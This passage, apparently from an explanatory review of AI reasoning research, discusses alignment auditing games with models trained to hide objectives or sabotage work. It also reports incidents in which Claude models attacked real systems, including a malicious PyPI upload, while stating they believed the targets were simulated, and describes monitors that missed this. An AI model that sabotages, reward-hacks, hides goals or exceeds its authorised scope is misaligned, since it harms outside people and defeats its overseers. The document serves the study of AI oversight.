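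Cheng and colleagues also didn't show people the same trials in both orders. Crowd workers only checked the ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was. But Cheng and colleagues did compare the models with the historical verdicts. They took a formula that can overweight or underweight prior beliefs and new evidence, and fitted it to the verdicts of each court session, 56,623 cases in all. When told to follow the fitted formula, the stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5% to 9% better than when told to play a persona. However, the evidence in each real trial was heard in only one order, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the courts of the time also favoured first impressions.

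### Looking for an objective that somebody planted

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have an objective or habit and not to reveal it. Auditors who don't know what it is then investigate the model. This is closer to oversight than a trial or a party game is, because the auditors must form the hypothesis themselves, and the trainers can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

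Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly exploited flaws in how its answers earned rewards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered this. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described a model-based agent that played the same game. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that interpret its activations. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis.

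Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, which is less than one might expect. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed with probability $1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%$. Either the runs tended to make the same mistake, or the pooling step missed the right answer when one of them had found it. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so 42% may overstate the agent's ability. The comparison with people is loose, since there were only four human teams and a team of researchers is not equivalent to one run of a program.

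AuditBench is a larger test of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could converse with the model, set its instructions and use one extra tool. It could then offer up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The table shows the success rate with some of the tools, over 16 runs for each of the 56 models.

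| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answers* | 51.6% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages* | 53.2% |
| Letting the model continue plain text* | 58.0% |

*A second model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor.

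A run succeeds if any one of the auditor's ten guesses is correct, so these scores hardly test whether it can pick the best explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the auditor keeps a list of candidate behaviours while it works and cuts the list to ten at the end. A failed run therefore usually means that the auditor never listed the right hypothesis, although it may sometimes have listed it and then cut it.

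To improve the auditor, it helps to know why the agent failed to form the right hypothesis. Sometimes it had no evidence for it. One model praised everything researchers from Anthropic showed it and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to ordinary conversation rarely thought of claiming to work at Anthropic, so it rarely saw the behaviour. When the tool let the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

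In other runs, agents had the evidence but misread it. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's reports described this, but agents took it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A tool identified internal features connected with competitive programming, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

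Extra evidence could also lead the agents away from explanations they would have found without it. Agents with Petri's reports often looked for self-preservation, which agents without them almost never considered. Those with reports detected a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents that had only conversation. But the reports helped agents detect another model's tendency to defer to users even when the users were wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41.

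An auditor can fail to identify a model's behaviour because of poor evidence as well as poor reasoning. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three of a model's answers to questions about itself, with no list of possible behaviours. For 14 AuditBench models, the auditor named at least the right topic in 38% of draws. They also trained new models on the outputs of these 14, and the copies were much more likely to disclose what they did. Given three of the copies' answers, the same auditor named at least the right topic in 78% of draws. The auditor's ability was the same in both cases, so much of what it missed with the original models must have been missing from their answers. However, naming the topic is an easier standard than describing the behaviour.

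### A correct explanation lost on the way up

An audit can also fail after a person or an automated agent has found the explanation. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent then held about 2,100 conversations with the models and wrote summaries, scores and an overall report on each. A human auditor had two hours to say which of the five were saboteurs.

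The human auditor classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each of the three saboteurs was one and less than 50% suspicion of each of the two harmless models. The agent's overall reports and average scores pointed to only one saboteur. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two as well, but it left this out of the overall reports. The sabotage also didn't stand out in the averages, because all five models, including the harmless ones, often behaved oddly. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

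The human auditor had two advantages that an overseer may not have. The auditor already had the hypothesis of sabotage from the rules of the game, and only had to work out which models it applied to. Text from some of the saboteurs also revealed what they were doing. In one conversation, a model's private reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic.

### Why intentions have no reliable answer key

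The trainers in an auditing game know what they trained a model to do, but the model may not intend it. For example, a model that grows more enthusiastic in every conversation need not be trying to achieve anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to infer intentions from behaviour. Testing a program that detects when a model is deceiving someone on purpose requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of them.

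One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model that assessed loan applications raises the same question. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Its summaries would look the same whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had simply acquired a habit of writing that way.

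If we know two of the following, what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, we can often infer the third. A dog presumably wants the food on the table, so if it waits until everybody has left the room, we can guess that it thinks somebody would stop it. Researchers are unsure what a language model believes and what it wants, if it wants anything. They can only observe its behaviour, and many combinations of beliefs and goals would fit that behaviour.

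A chatbot's behaviour is also an unusually poor guide to what it believes, because it consists of statements. A person who claims to have no key and then unlocks the door shows by acting that they knew they had one. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there is no such action to show which statement it believes, if either.

A model's beliefs may also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to abandon the claim. In another test, Gemini played characters such as a secret agent who lies to the president, and it nearly always dropped the role once they told it that it could stop role-playing. They infer that the first prompt may have changed what Gemini took itself to be, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie, whereas the role-play prompt seems to have started a fiction.

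Such follow-up tests are the best method available. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can likewise change what a model has read and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model had the proposed belief or goal. Smith and colleagues think models that take actions may be easier to interpret than models that only talk, but they warn that real incidents also have more competing explanations.

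In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model had written that its main target was a simulated character, so one obvious explanation was that it believed this.

If so, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. The investigators restarted the task in a simulation, each time adding more such evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work. After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. It still continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in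 3 of 25 runs.

The belief that the model expressed when questioned therefore did not control what it did. The model may still have believed something different while working on the task, since a model's beliefs may depend on the context. The number of models whose words and actions conflicted also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. Only three showed a clear mismatch when the investigators asked just whether the target was real.

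Mythos 5 made a simple abductive error in its reasoning about the target. It often concluded that the target was an AI because the target's software project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In the notation of the court example, the file's $\lambda$ is about 1, so it should not change the odds. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

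Random errors would sometimes have pointed the other way. Järviniemi and colleagues take the pattern as support for motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They also suggest that its safety training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, which could explain why its answers were better than its actions. To test this, they would need details of how Anthropic trained the model.

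## What the findings imply for a model used as overseer

When an agent does something odd, its overseer needs to know why, because the right response depends on the cause. An agent that misread its instructions needs clearer ones, while an agent that was hiding something shouldn't be running. The UK AI Security Institute's introduction to monitoring, *Technical primer* (2026), likewise lists mistakes separately from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Hardly any of the experiments on defeasible and causal reasoning put a model in the overseer's position, so most of their implications for oversight are extrapolated.

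### A deleted log

Suppose an agent tidies up a server and deletes the log of its own actions. The overseer considers that the agent may have wanted to conceal something, or may have misread an instruction about which files to remove. The deletion is a collider, meaning a common effect of these two possible causes, so the noisy-OR formula applies.

The numbers here are invented. Concealment has a prior probability of 0.02 and a strength of 0.8, so an agent with something to conceal deletes the log 80% of the time. Misreading has a prior of 0.1 and the same strength. The leak is the probability that the log disappears for a reason the overseer hasn't listed, such as a cleanup script or a full disk.

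The overseer now checks how the agent understood its instructions and rules out a misreading. If the leak is 0.001, the probability of concealment is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8002}{0.02 \times 0.8002 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 0.94.$$

If the leak is 0.05, it is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.81}{0.02 \times 0.81 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.25.$$

The table adds the probability of concealment before the check, and after a check that confirms the misreading.

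| Leak | Before the check | Misreading confirmed | Misreading ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17% | 2% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 2% | 25% |

The leak is the probability that a session's logs disappear for a reason nobody listed. With the smaller leak, ruling out one innocent cause leads the overseer to assign concealment a probability close to 1, but with the larger leak, an unlisted innocent cause is still three times as likely as concealment. The two explanations are equally likely at a leak of about 0.016, so the overseer's conclusion depends on whether this happens more or less often than about once in sixty sessions.

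In the collider studies, most models relied on the listed causes more heavily than people did, and a few behaved as if the leak were close to zero. An overseer that reasoned this way about the log would reach the verdict in the first row. But no collider study tested oversight, and applying the results to the log requires two extrapolations. The first is from invented stories about cities and religion to the behaviour of software, where a model may produce many innocent explanations for a missing file without being prompted. The second is from a prompt that describes how a world works to a situation that nobody has fully described.

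Treating a list of possible causes as complete can also lead the overseer to clear an agent that is hiding something. This would happen if the overseer listed only innocent causes, as Gemma 4 12B usually did when it explained Stephan's conduct.

### Where a model may judge better than a person

When the check confirms the misreading, the probability of concealment falls to about 2% with either leak. People may not lower it that far. A reviewer who explained away as weakly as the students in the collider studies would still suspect the agent of concealment, even though the misreading already explained the deletion.

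The students also treated independent causes as connected. A reviewer who did this would think an agent more likely to conceal things just because it often misreads instructions. That is a mistake if the two faults are independent, though it could be sensible if poor training produces both. Most models made neither error with the cover stories, so Dettki and colleagues suggest that models could complement human judges.

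The models were also consistent. No model's answers differed significantly between the stories about sociology, weather and economics. Dettki and colleagues also fitted a causal network to ten of the eleven judgments and used it to predict the eleventh. These predictions were about as accurate for several models as for people, or more accurate, especially when the models used a chain of thought. An overseer this consistent is predictable, so it is easier to test before anyone relies on it. But it will also repeat its mistakes. If its leak is too small, it will wrongly accuse one agent after another in the same circumstances.

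Oversight can also involve more material than one person could review. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models wrote and did, for cases in which a model had unexpectedly reached the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years. The search found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier, much smaller search, also by a model, had missed one of the four.

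One way to combine these strengths would be for the model to work out what the listed causes imply and for a person to look for causes missing from the list. This goes beyond the evidence, since Dettki and colleagues mention teams of people and models only as a subject for future work.

### Keeping the first verdict

Several models kept a conclusion about the zibber after a new fact had defeated it, and models acting as a court convicted more often when they saw the incriminating evidence first. If the same happens in oversight, an overseer that first reads a suspicious command could still believe the agent was hiding something after learning that a scheduled script had removed the log. An overseer that first reads a reassuring summary could clear the agent and then discount the command. There is less evidence for this second danger, because the court experiment covers both directions but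 the zibber analysis left out cases where a model first answered "no".

An investigation by Anthropic shows how a first verdict can be wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In the worst case, which was separate from the incident in the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later withdrew its first assessment and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have relied on a model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model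 believed.

Some reluctance to change a verdict is useful, though, because new evidence may come from the agent under investigation. An overseer that drops a suspicion whenever it reads a plausible excuse would be worse than one that changes its verdict too rarely. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

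It should be possible for an overseer to ignore irrelevant facts and still give up defeated conclusions. In Sadhu and colleagues' conversations about branching categories, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts. GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%, but it also almost never gave up a defeated conclusion about default rules. Gemma 4 31B ignored irrelevant facts just as reliably, and it usually revised its conclusions about default rules when it should have.

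### Reading instructions by their literal form

Suppose the agent was told, "If the disk is full, delete the old logs," and deleted them when the disk was half empty. Read literally, the instruction doesn't cover a disk with free space, so the agent broke no rule. Most people would take the "if" to mean "only if", as they do with a promise to pay for mowing the lawn. Now suppose the disk was full, but a court had ordered the company to preserve its records. The court order is a disabler, and an overseer that ignores it would approve of an agent that deleted the logs and fault one that kept them.

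Models have shown both kinds of literal reading. GPT-5 and eleven other models seemed to follow the truth table even with promises, and recent open-weight models almost never withdrew a conclusion in Belief-R when a disabler was only implied. No model in these tests had to judge whether another agent had followed its instructions, so the tests' relevance to oversight is an inference.

Unstated limits matter in practice. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. A strictly literal overseer could find no sentence in the prompt that Opus 4.7 had disobeyed. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack,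 the model went ahead significantly less often, so it could evidently respect a limit once something in the text pointed to it.

The models' literal answers may also come from the wording of the questions. An overseer's prompt can instead ask what the person who wrote the instruction would have wanted. Literal reading has advantages too, because an agent can't justify an action by claiming an intention its user never had, and a second reviewer can check the verdict against the text. An overseer could answer separately what the instruction says and what its writer would have wanted, then pass the case to a person whenever the answers differ. Nobody seems to have tested this.

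### When a second opinion repeats the first mistake

A company might ask a second model to check the first one's verdict. How much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of questions. If they instead match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account.

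Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the written answers of other models without a list of correct answers. All nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. Shared errors could produce this result without favouritism, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. An overseer could likewise accept an agent's bad reason for deleting a log because it would have reasoned the same way.

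Research has found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend using a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was also higher between models with the same developer or architecture.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three equally good forecasters have errors with correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts leaves a share of the error variance equal to

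$$\frac{1+2r}{3}.$$

This is 85% for a correlation of 0.77. It would be about 47% for people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But the figure for models probably overstates their shared mistakes, because when an event with a 50% chance happens, every forecaster who correctly said 50% is off by the same amount, although none reasoned badly. The human range also comes from earlier research on different questions.

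The closest study to two overseers checking each other is Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models simple claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

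$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, this would rise to 9.8%.

Taking the second overseer from a different developer, as is often suggested, may reduce shared errors only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their activations, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's own error rate from 20% to 15% cuts them to 6.8%. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller than in the example, with shared errors of 8.9% instead of 9.8%, and with a second way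 of reading the activations the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Adding more overseers may not help much, since Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

A human reviewer can make the same mistakes as the models. In Arthur's study, people were right 84.6% of the time on story problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7% of the time on those that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. On the latter problems, a human check would have been no better than a coin toss, though some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

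A second opinion is still useful. In the example with a correlation of 0.36, the second overseer rejects about half of the false claims that the first one accepts. People also seem to leave more room than models do for unlisted causes, and the case of the log depends on how much room to leave. Two overseers of an agent can also look at different files, whereas a false claim about arithmetic leaves nothing to investigate. It is unknown how strongly their errors would correlate then, because these studies mostly used factual questions and forecasts.

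### Rival hypotheses and base rates

The simplest remedy is to ask the overseer for other explanations before it gives a verdict. Some evidence supports this. Arthur cites earlier work in which models judged everyday explanations better when given explicit criteria for a good explanation. Microsoft's diagnostic system also became more accurate with a simulated panel that includes a sceptical doctor, but it is not known how much of the gain came from the sceptic.

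Asking a model for rival explanations requires it to generate hypotheses, which models did less well than choosing among them. A longer list may also look complete when it isn't. It would therefore make sense to tell the model to reserve some probability for "a cause not listed here". The collider studies didn't test whether this instruction would raise a model's leak.

Base rates would make that reserved probability less arbitrary. Being given frequencies helped people in Lombrozo's experiments with alien diseases, but no comparable result exists for models acting as overseers. The calculation for the log shows that an overseer needs to know how often logs disappear when nobody is concealing anything, as well as how often agents conceal things.

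A company could estimate the leak, the probability of an unexplained deletion, from sessions in which investigators found nothing wrong. In 200 such sessions, a leak of 0.05 would produce about ten unexplained deletions, while a leak of 0.001 would probably produce none. But some of those sessions may contain concealment that the investigators missed. If the true leak is 0.001 and they miss every case, the company will estimate it at about 0.017. The probability that the overseer assigns to concealment would then drop from 94% to 49%, making it more likely to miss the next case.

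### More evidence, in more than one order

An overseer can also read the evidence in two orders and compare the verdicts, a test that the experiment with court cases supports. If the verdicts differ, at least one of them depends on something other than the evidence. The difference doesn't show which one, and averaging them is only a guess at the right answer. The order of the questions also matters. When Sadhu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B how a fact affected a hypothesis before asking whether the hypothesis still held, its bias gap grew from 67 to 82 points.

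A more radical version is to show each piece of evidence to a model that hasn't seen the rest. Anthropic did this with the PyPI incident. Separate copies of Mythos 5 each saw the output of one action and judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But the original model attributed the evidence to a simulation in the remaining 72%, so the gap is still very large. This method should help an overseer that has become attached to one explanation, though the experiment tested the agent that had acted, not an overseer. Its weakness is that some evidence means little by itself, such as a deleted file that looks harmless to a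 model that doesn't know what it contained.

Gathering new evidence is the best supported of these remedies. It helped both Microsoft's diagnostic system and the AuditBench agents, although some extra material made the agents less successful. Evidence is most useful when the rival explanations predict different results. Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model into closely related situations and seeing how its behaviour changes. In the case of the log, the overseer could replay the session with a log that contains nothing worth hiding.

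Suppose an agent trying to conceal something would delete the harmless log 5% of the time, and an agent with some unlisted routine reason would delete it 90% of the time. If the agent deletes it again, the odds of concealment fall by a factor of 18. For the overseer with a leak of 0.05, the probability of concealment falls from 25% to about 2%, and it can close the case. For the overseer with a leak of 0.001, the probability falls only from 94% to 48%, so it needs another test. Even a well-chosen test doesn't remove the effect of the leak.

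Replays can also correct the impression left by a single run. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic resampled the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the other runs. Replays also have limits, because an agent restarted in the middle of a session may carry on with what it was doing. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when a reminder about which systems were in scope came last in the text, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

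Companies can't investigate every action this thoroughly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes of the agent's activations, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. An overseer in such a system can suspend judgment, which the yes-or-no tests in the earlier studies didn't allow. The first layers still determine which cases get a closer look, so accepting an innocent explanation too early can end the inquiry.

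### Evidence from inside the agent

An overseer that reads only what an agent writes depends on the agent to write down its reasons. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved towards monitoring models' activations and investigating the causes of bad behaviour.

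*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one tool for this, which translates activations into ordinary text. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description carries information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Agents with the tool also outperformed the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. This is direct evidence that internal activity can help an overseer find a hidden cause.

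The descriptions can be wrong because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward truth. Anthropic treats a result as meaningful only when a second tool points to similar concepts. In the PyPI incident, the internal evidence only weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's investigators still trust written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Yet such statements had misled both the investigators' first assessment and one of their monitors. Lindsey's team says its internal monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

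Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they exploit flaws in how their work is rewarded, and that probes can detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A signal for this kind of cheating also doesn't mean there is one for concealment. Even a reliable sign that the agent was thinking about concealment would not settle why it deleted the log, because an agent worried that the deletion will look like concealment is thinking about it too.

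It matters whose activations the overseer reads. Gorbett and colleagues read the activations of the judging models. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate than the models' answers. The errors were at least as correlated as before. Reading the activations of the agent under investigation, by contrast, gives the overseer evidence that the transcript may not contain. For the deleted log, that evidence could change the probability of concealment even if the overseer reasoned in the same way.
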